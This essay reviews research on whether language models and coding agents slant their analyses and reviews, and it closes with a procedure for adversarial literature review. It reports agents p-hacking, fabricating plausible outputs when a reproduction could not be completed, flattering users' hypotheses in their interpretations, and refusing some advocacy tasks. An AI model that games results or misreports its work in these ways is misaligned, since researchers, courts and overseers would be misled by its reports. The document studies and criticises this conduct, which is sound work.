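Data analysis is closer to citation, because the model has to report on material it has been given. *P-hacking* means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives a statistically significant result. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two coding agents, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, would do this under pressure. The agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect.

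Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the agents refused direct requests for significant results and called them scientific misconduct. When the prompt instead described the search as a way to report uncertainty, both agents tried one specification after another, and their estimates grew. The inflation was larger where the study's design left more choices open. The agents therefore resisted only when they recognised the request as improper, and a researcher could easily write the second kind of prompt in good faith.

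*Inference after coding agents* (2026) accepts that an agent's own caution against p-hacking is useful, but finds that it provides no statistical guarantee. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on subsamples of the data to estimate how readily it selects an analysis because the result looks favourable.

In other tests, the agent introduced the slant when it described its results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the same two products tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. One prompt told them to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. For Claude Code, that prompt affected only the verdicts. Codex accepted either of two measures as support in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20, although a difference that small could be chance. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, a blog post about this work,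 says that supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90% and that the agent had changed which results it reported, not its analysis.

Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, reports the same impression from using Claude Code. It carried out his instructions, but its interpretations of the results seemed to be guesses at what he wanted to hear. He suspects that his wording influenced them, but calls this a hunch. If the pattern is real, it closely resembles misdescribing a cited paper, with the regression output in place of the source and the agent's interpretation in place of the citing claim.

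A related study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), gave the agents published papers to reproduce. At first, both agents correctly reported that one analysis could not be completed. After a prompt to favour results close to the original, they made up plausible outputs instead, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper's PDF. Vaughan reports that the same prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74%, but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. Like a user's suggestion, a push towards the published result helps when that result is right, so an average over both kinds of task would hide most of the harm.

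### When the instruction is to attack or to praise

Balani and Panda ran the test that most resembles adversarial review. They gave a model a statistical summary of an invented study with one of four instructions, none of which required a false statement. The first two were to give a neutral account and to give an honest one. The third was to be "as brutally critical as possible" and look only for weaknesses. The fourth was to search for any sign that the findings were meaningful and argue for them persuasively.

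Of the four sets of results, the first showed a real effect. The second was confounded, because the lengths of the responses being compared explained the apparent difference. The third had plenty of data and showed no effect, and the fourth had too few observations to tell whether there was one. The model reported on each combination 30 times, and a judge model compared each report's conclusion with the correct one. The table shows how often the conclusion was wrong.

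| Results | Neutral | Honest | Find support | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, enough data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the model was told to attack a real effect, its errors leaned against the effect. It treated a sound result as suspect, citing the sample size or how even the effects were across tasks, though it didn't deny the numbers. Anyone who relied on the model's account would think the finding was weaker than it was.

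The instruction to find support had no such effect. The model did not overstate the confounded result or the clear null. It got the small study wrong every time, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the user wanted: it called the result a credible null when the data were inconclusive. Only 5 of the 480 reports made a result look better than it was. The 97% and the 100% therefore reflect errors in different directions, a difference that would be missed by counting only how often the conclusion changed.

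The abstract mentions only those two combinations and leaves out the 70% for attacks on the small study. It also says that confounding almost entirely prevented changes of tone, but attacks changed the tone of 83% of the reports on confounded data.

The 97% figure has several weaknesses. Every report on the real effect described the same summary, so the 30 repeats are weak evidence of how the model would treat other findings. The model was told to look only for weaknesses, and a list of weaknesses can read like a wrong conclusion even if each item is fair. The judge was also inconsistent: it was supposed to mark "tone only" when the conclusion was still essentially correct, but it gave that label to all 30 critical reports on the real effect, including 29 it had also marked as wrong. Balani and Panda don't name the model or the judge, so readers can't tell whether the result applies to current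 systems.

### Arguing an assigned side

Assigning a model a side can also change which sources it finds. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking program that first has a model write an imaginary article about a claim. The program then searches for real documents resembling that article, turns them into questions and answers, and gives a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write articles that supported each of 500 claims, refuted it, or weighed both sides.

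The documents retrieved for the supporting and refuting articles differed noticeably. The overlap between the two sets (the number of documents in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.42. The researchers describe about half of the retrieved documents as unique to each side, but if the sets were the same size, an overlap of 0.42 means that 41% of each set was missing from the other. For refuting and balanced articles, the overlap was 0.56, which means 28% on the same assumption.

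The verdicts barely changed. Supporting articles raised the share of claims judged true by 4 percentage points, or about 20 claims, and refuting articles changed no category by more than 0.8 points. The last step may have relied on the documents that both searches found, or the documents that differed may have contained much the same information. Either way, the assignment mostly affected which documents the program read. In a literature review, the equivalent would be selective citation. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that many search products cover only one side when the question favors it.

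The model refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, such as "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to write a refuting article for only two. Bakke and Heggelund see this as a built-in negative bias. The choice of claims may explain much of the difference, since the unmodified program judged two thirds of them false. If most of the claims were true, a model that avoids arguing for falsehoods might refuse to refute claims more often than to support them.

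Bakke and Heggelund's examples include what looks like an invented attribution. The model was given the claim that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. When told to support the claim, it wrote that Walter Isaacson's "2008" biography of Jobs, which came out in 2011, revealed an approach to Connery. When told to refute the claim, it called the refusal a popular myth. They didn't measure how often the articles misused real sources, because the program needed the articles only as search queries.

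Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. A London School of Economics press release, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), reports that arguments packed with information persuaded best, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

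This is a good reason to distrust a persuasive case written by a model, but it doesn't show that the errors lean one way. An argument with more facts has more chances for error, and a model that uses obscure facts will make more mistakes even if it has no tendency to exaggerate. Some of the false claims may also have understated the case for the side they were meant to help, so counting them doesn't show which way they lean.

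### Court filings

Lawyers use models to argue an assigned side in real cases, and judges sometimes publish the errors that result. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material invented by AI. The software vendor Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

Charlotin sorts the errors much as citation researchers do. Pfefferkorn says Charlotin's categories cover invented cases, false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that later rulings have overturned. One court decision can involve several errors. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the database records ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation.

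Fabricated citations were the most frequent type of error in the database up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. This ranking probably reflects which errors get detected more than which errors models make, because opposing lawyers can expose an invented case much more easily than a misrepresented one. The database also doesn't count filings in which every citation was correct.

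Even a complete list of the cases misrepresented in filings would not show which way models lean, because lawyers choose which of a model's descriptions to use. Suppose a model misdescribes 20 precedents, ten in the client's favour and ten against. The lawyer keeps nine of the helpful ones but rejects eight of the harmful ones because they are no use to the argument. Nine of the eleven errors in the filing, or 82%, then favour the client, even though the model's own errors were evenly split. The other side has much more reason to report the nine than the two, so the published record would look even more lopsided.

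The lawyer may also have asked for authorities supporting one side, or may have stretched a precedent without the model's help. A filing shows only the final text, so a researcher would need the prompts and the model's first drafts, including passages the lawyer deleted, to separate these causes.

### Reviews of a disputed literature

None of these studies recorded which way a model's descriptions erred when it reviewed papers for or against a disputed scientific conclusion, so the direction of those errors is not established. The studies of user opinion gave the model no source to describe. The persuasion study checked whether claims were true, not whether a cited paper made them. Bakke and Heggelund's program read real documents, but they measured its searches and verdicts, not its descriptions of the documents. Balani and Panda gave the model both a result to report and a side to take,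 but the result was a table of invented statistics, which leaves less room for interpretation than a paper with its own abstract, caveats and spin.

Going by the indirect evidence, many models will probably shift towards an opinion the user reveals, especially where the model has no settled view, though some current models will hardly move. Telling a model to attack a sound finding can make its account of that finding too negative. If this carries over to papers, a model told to argue against melatonin would understate the results of trials that support it.

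A model's prior view could still weaken an attack it was assigned to write, and the refusals in Bakke and Heggelund's test suggest that a model's judgment of a claim can override its instructions. Refusals are easy to see, but it would not be easy to see a model understate the findings of opposing trials, and none of these experiments was set up to detect that. They also can't be used to estimate what share of a review's citations either effect would distort.

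## Can a language model be used as an adversarial reviewer?

An *adversarial reviewer* is a person or model assigned to find the strongest case against a claim or paper. The reviewer must notice problems in the text, including citations that misdescribe their sources, and describe other work accurately when using it as an objection. Researchers have tested models much more thoroughly on the first task.

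### Finding planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each error concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or a general matter, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Reviewers received a clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, each with one error of each type. Three judge models then decided which errors each review had identified.

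The study tested twelve systems. Eight came from running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the coding agent Claude Code with two prompts each, one a single-sentence request for a referee report and the other nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Three were publicly available reviewing tools. The last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, whose citation module has to download the cited papers and compare them with the text's descriptions of them.

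In the table, "false flags" are the share of all problems reported in the clean copies that the judges considered clearly wrong.

| System | Citation errors caught, astrophysics | Citation errors caught, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 60.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
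| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9% | 57.8% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 57.8% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 28.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 13.3% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 8.9% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 0% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
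| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9% | not run | under 9% | not run |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 0% | 0% | – | – |

In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 21 of the 45 citation errors and the next best system caught 12. The table slightly overstates this lead, because GPT-5.5 caught 13 with a medium-length prompt that the researchers tested separately. In machine learning, three systems did slightly better than Skepthical, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

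Citation errors were the hardest type to find. Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical errors in the same astrophysics papers. More serious citation errors were easier to catch, but most systems still missed many of them. These are averages over all the systems except OpenReviewer-8B and PaperAudit-Bench:

| Planted citation error | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle: a slightly shifted value, or a dropped detail of method | 8.7% | 21.5% |
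| Clear: a dropped condition, or the wrong kind of study | 13.1% | 31.1% |
| Blatant: a reversed conclusion, or an unrelated topic | 24.3% | 51.9% |

In astrophysics, the average system missed citation errors three times out of four, even when the citation reversed its source's conclusion or credited the source with an unrelated topic. Models also often broaden findings by dropping conditions when they summarise papers. A model reviewing another model's text may therefore miss the kind of error that text is most likely to contain.

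The advantage of retrieval disappeared in machine learning partly because more of the planted errors there were detectable without opening the source, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. By the researchers' classification, 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning were of this kind, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. But this explains only about a quarter of the improvement from astrophysics to machine learning. The three single models with the long prompt caught 16.7% of citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning, and would still have caught 39.6% in machine learning if the mix of errors had been the same in both fields. The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge of the machine learning literature is also better.

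Different models wrote the planted errors for the two fields, so the machine learning errors may also have been more obvious. Skepthical's score barely changed between fields, which counts against this, but Claude classified the errors in a single pass and nobody independently checked the classification.

A model that judges citations from memory compares the citing claim with what it learned in training about the source or the field, a weakness that this benchmark did not test. If it learned that the Hawthorne effect is real, it may accept a sentence that wrongly cites a critique as support for the effect, or flag an accurate description of the critique as an error. On disputed questions, its judgements could therefore favour the view it learned in training.

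Retrieval accounts for only part of Skepthical's success. Its citation module identified 11 of the 21 astrophysics citation errors that the system caught, and the other 10 appeared elsewhere in its reviews. Those 10 were 22% of the planted errors, about the same share that the better systems caught without retrieval. The module most often missed an error because it never selected the faulty claim for checking. It checks one claim for every 10,000 characters of text, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. In a paper with 80 citations, it would leave most of them unchecked.

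The false-flag rates are encouraging but easy to misread. Skepthical's 2.8% is the share of its 106 flags on clean astrophysics papers that were clearly wrong (about 3), not the share of sound citations it wrongly flags. It excludes flags that the judges found ambiguous. Half of all the false flags concerned mathematics. The judges agreed only moderately about whether general criticisms were valid, and the only human check covered detection on a single paper, not false flags.

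### Are the model's own criticisms right?

A benchmark of planted errors measures which of those errors a reviewer finds, but not whether its other criticisms are correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 92.3% of the criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers correct. The rates for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so roughly one in six of the models' criticisms was judged wrong, about twice the rate for the top-rated humans.

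However, the models' correct criticisms were more significant, so their reviews are useful to someone who can discard the wrong criticisms before forwarding the list to an editor, but much less so without that step. The comparison with top-rated reviewers is also demanding, since many authors receive weaker reviews than these.

Readers can mistake well-argued criticism for correct criticism. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, with reviews by Gemma 3 27B. About 45% of the weaknesses that humans raised concerned a paper's ideas, significance or limitations, compared with 38% of the model's. The model explained its reasoning more often and scored 1.77 for argument on a five-point scale, compared with 1.58 for humans. A prompt asking for expert-style criticism raised the model's score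 to 2.96, but closed less than half of the gap between the model and humans in what they criticized. Gemma itself assigned the labels, which agreed only weakly with human labels on argument. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the criticisms were true.

A model may also review too leniently unless someone asks it to look for faults. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate 898 conference papers. Most models gave higher scores than human reviewers did, especially to weaker papers. Llama 3.3 70B's scores were as much as 2.4 points above the human scores on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4's were about half a point below them at two of the three conferences. The paper also cites an earlier finding that models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations the authors had already disclosed.

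Using several models catches more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate when reviews are combined.

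Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar lack of overlap in astrophysics, where the citation errors that Skepthical caught were almost unrelated to those that Claude Code caught with the long prompt. If the two were fully independent, using both would catch about 61% of the errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone.

A review can also misdescribe the paper under review. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) took human-written reviews from two machine learning conferences and had a model insert false statements, such as a wrong number or a complaint that the paper lacks a comparison it in fact contains. The benchmark measures how well software can find these planted errors, not how often model-written reviews contain such errors.

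GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. It did better on single sentences, judging 80% of them correctly. Asking a model to check a list of separate claims therefore seems more promising than asking it whether a whole review is sound.

Lin and colleagues also had two experts compare 1,161 real reviews with the papers they discussed. The experts found 20 unsupported statements, or 1.7 per 100 reviews. The experts may have missed some, and the definition of an unsupported statement excludes opinions and unfair judgments of novelty. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about three others. A model trained for the task found all 20 but wrongly flagged about 250. Lin and colleagues present the trained model as a first filter, but Opus looks far more useful for a person with limited time.

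### "Someone has already done this"

A reviewer can reject a paper by claiming that earlier work contains its main result. A model could support this objection by inventing a paper or misdescribing a real one. *Nature*'s report, reposted as *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), says that dozens of academics raised concerns about manuscripts and reviews submitted to ICLR, including invented citations. These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have published figures on how often reviews that deny a paper's novelty cite invented prior work.

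Invented papers are probably the lesser problem because an author can often expose them by searching for their titles. A real paper that resembles the new one takes longer to rule out. Suppose a researcher proposes a trial of melatonin in shift workers over 65, and a model cites one trial in shift workers and another in people over 65 as evidence that the question is settled. Both papers are real and relevant, but neither answers the question.

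*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports that leading models accurately classified questions as studied or open when asked directly. In ordinary answers to researchers, however, they readily mentioned prior study but obscured what remained open. The paper also cites a case in which a model dismissed a new combination after finding its parts in separate papers. These errors seem to lean toward understating what is new, and asking "Which part of this question has no answer yet?" may avoid them.

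Stricter novelty checks do not solve the problem by themselves. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested such checks on 1,060 research proposals and found that those which rejected more old ideas also tended to reject more new ones. Comparing each claim in a proposal with specific earlier work did better, and giving this evidence to a judge model cut its false-alarm rate from 11.8% to 1.5%. The researchers were testing their own method, which may work because an objection to one claim no longer leads to rejection of the whole proposal.

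Models don't always lean against novelty. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) reports that models gave papers the highest novelty score regardless of the experts' scores. The instructions a model receives probably affect which way it leans. For example, *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a research system whose literature agent assumes that the central claim is already known and searches for proof. This makes the system address prior work early, but it also gives the agent a conclusion to argue for. The description does not include a test of how accurately the agent reports what it finds.

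### Why slant matters more than the error rate

Suppose ten papers support a conclusion and ten oppose it. A reader starts with even odds, and each paper is independent and shifts the odds by a factor of two. The ten supporting papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ and the ten opposing papers divide them by 2¹⁰, so the reader should end where they began. Misdescriptions change this as follows:

| Misdescribed papers | Appear to support | Appear to oppose | Odds for the conclusion |
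|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Two opposing papers described as supporting | 12 | 8 | 16 to 1 |
| One error in each direction | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Two errors in each direction | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Two opposing papers described as neutral | 10 | 8 | 4 to 1 |

Each reversed paper moves a factor of two from one side to the other, so it changes the odds by a factor of four. Two reversals in the same direction change the odds by a factor of 16, which turns a probability of 50% into 94%. Those two errors leave the reader almost certain of something the evidence does not support, while four errors, two in each direction, cancel out.

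Random errors don't always cancel, but their harm grows more slowly than that of one-sided errors. Two errors that are equally likely to go either way cancel half the time and otherwise produce odds of 16 to 1 or 1 to 16. With *n* reversals in one direction, the odds are wrong by a factor of 4ⁿ. With *n* random reversals, the typical surplus in one direction is about √*n*, so the factor is nearer 4^√*n*. Four one-sided reversals give 256 to 1, while four random ones typically give about 16 to 1. Repeating the review with new random errors would also reveal the problem because the answers would differ, whereas a slanted model could give the same wrong answer every time.

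The size of the effect depends on how strong and independent the papers are. If each paper shifted the odds by a factor of only 1.2, two one-sided reversals would produce odds of about 2 to 1. Papers from the same laboratory or dataset add less than separate studies. Many misdescriptions only soften or inflate a finding, which distorts the odds less than reversing it.

### A working procedure

Someone who wants to use a model against a conclusion can reduce these risks with five steps. Only some of them have evidence behind them:

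| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Give the model the full text of every paper it cites | Direct tests, with mixed results |
| Require a quoted passage for every claim about a paper | Indirect evidence |
| Run the review once for the conclusion and once against it | Reasoning alone |
| Use a checker that does not know which side each claim served | Reasoning alone |
| Have a person read the citations that carry the verdict | Indirect evidence; the choice of citations rests on reasoning |

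The tool must fetch the full text of the papers whether or not the model requests it. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could download papers from arXiv but never did, even with the long prompt. Full text will probably help most in specialised disputes where the model has little knowledge, but He et al. found that it helped only when the search also located the right sentences. If a paper is unavailable, the review should note this and leave its claim unverified.

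**Quoted passages.** For each claim about a paper, the model should copy the sentence that supports it, and ordinary software should confirm that the sentence appears in the paper. Skepthical uses a similar rule for numbers, and its software discards some findings if it can't locate the quotation. Nobody has compared the system with and without that rule. False alarms fell when novelty judges received claim-by-claim evidence, which suggests that requiring quotations may help, but that evidence included more than quotations.

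An accurate quotation can still mislead, so it is worth asking for two passages from each important paper, one that supports the claim and the one that most limits it. This addition is also based only on reasoning.

A user can run the model twice, once to support a claim and once to refute it. The two runs can start by searching separately, because Bakke and Heggelund found that programs given these opposing instructions may retrieve quite different documents. The user then combines the papers and has both runs describe all of them, which keeps the choice of papers separate from the accuracy of the descriptions. The prompts should not reveal what the user believes, and both should ask for the strongest case that the papers support. Balani and Panda's results show the danger of a single run told to look only for weaknesses, since their model misjudged a sound finding in nearly every report.

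Comparing the runs reveals some causes of slant but not others. Suppose the model's prior view is that melatonin works:

| Cause of the errors | Run for melatonin | Run against melatonin | Will comparison reveal them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned side | Favour melatonin | Go against melatonin | Usually, because the descriptions differ |
| The model's prior view | Favour melatonin | Favour melatonin | Often not, because the descriptions agree |
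| Carelessness | Either direction | Either direction | Sometimes |

Agreement between the runs is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate. Using another company's model for one of the runs may help, since different systems catch different errors, but models trained on similar literature may share prior biases.

The user removes each description from its argument and mixes the descriptions from both runs, so that the checker can't see which side each one came from. The checker should first read the source and write down what the paper found, and only then see the description. Skepthical does something similar with numbers. It gives a second model only the quoted passage, without the first models' answers, and has it state the number. Hiding the side should stop the checker from being stricter with one side's claims, but the checker's own bias about melatonin could still make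 it catch more errors on one side than the other.

Ordinary expert review is not enough as a last step. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) studied 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. Reviewers reading for ideas and methods may not open the references, so someone needs to be assigned to do that.

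The person can decide what to read by asking how the verdict would change if each description were wrong. If the verdict depends mostly on one large trial, the person should read that first. If many papers have similar weight, the person can read a random sample. In the example with two reversed papers, 12 papers appear to support the conclusion and 8 to oppose it. Reading six of the 12 and four of the 8 gives a 77% chance of finding at least one of the two errors, which would be a reason to read the rest. The sample should include the same proportion of papers from each side, because correcting only the errors that favour one side would itself slant the verdict.

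### When a fallible reviewer is still useful

An objection from an unreliable source can still be useful if someone can check it quickly. Suppose a model produces the objection that the percentages in a table add up to 115%. A reader can confirm this in a minute, while finding the mistake without help might have taken an afternoon. It doesn't matter how the model found the mistake or how many of its other objections were wrong.

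The average time it takes to find a correct objection is the time needed to check one objection divided by the share that are correct. If a check takes five minutes and 85% of objections are correct, as in the comparison with human reviewers, finding each correct one takes about six minutes. If only 15% are correct, it takes about 33 minutes, which may still be worthwhile if it reveals a fatal error in the paper. The same drop in accuracy matters far more when a check takes three hours, because the time per correct objection then rises from about three and a half hours to 20.

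Many objections are easy to check when the model quotes the passage they rely on. For example, a reader can check "The trial ended after 12 weeks" against the quotation and the page it came from. "The literature as a whole contradicts this" is harder to check, because the reader has to know which papers the model left out. Objections about novelty can also take a lot of work to check when they rely on real papers that partly overlap with the new one.

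A reviewer can use a model to generate 30 objections in a minute and leave the authors to answer them. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Nature* that reviews he suspected a model had written were long and asked for analyses that were not standard in his field. ICLR requires reviewers who use a model to disclose it and holds them responsible for its output, which gives them a reason to check the objections before submitting them.

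Checking a model's objections also doesn't reveal the ones it never raised. Suppose there is an even chance that an astrophysics paper contains a blatantly wrong citation. The average system would catch such an error 24% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance of an error falls only from 50% to about 43%, assuming no false alarms. A model that already favours the paper's conclusion might miss more of the objections that matter, even if every objection it raises passes a check. A user can therefore act on an objection that survives checking, but a lack of objections is only weak evidence that the paper is sound.
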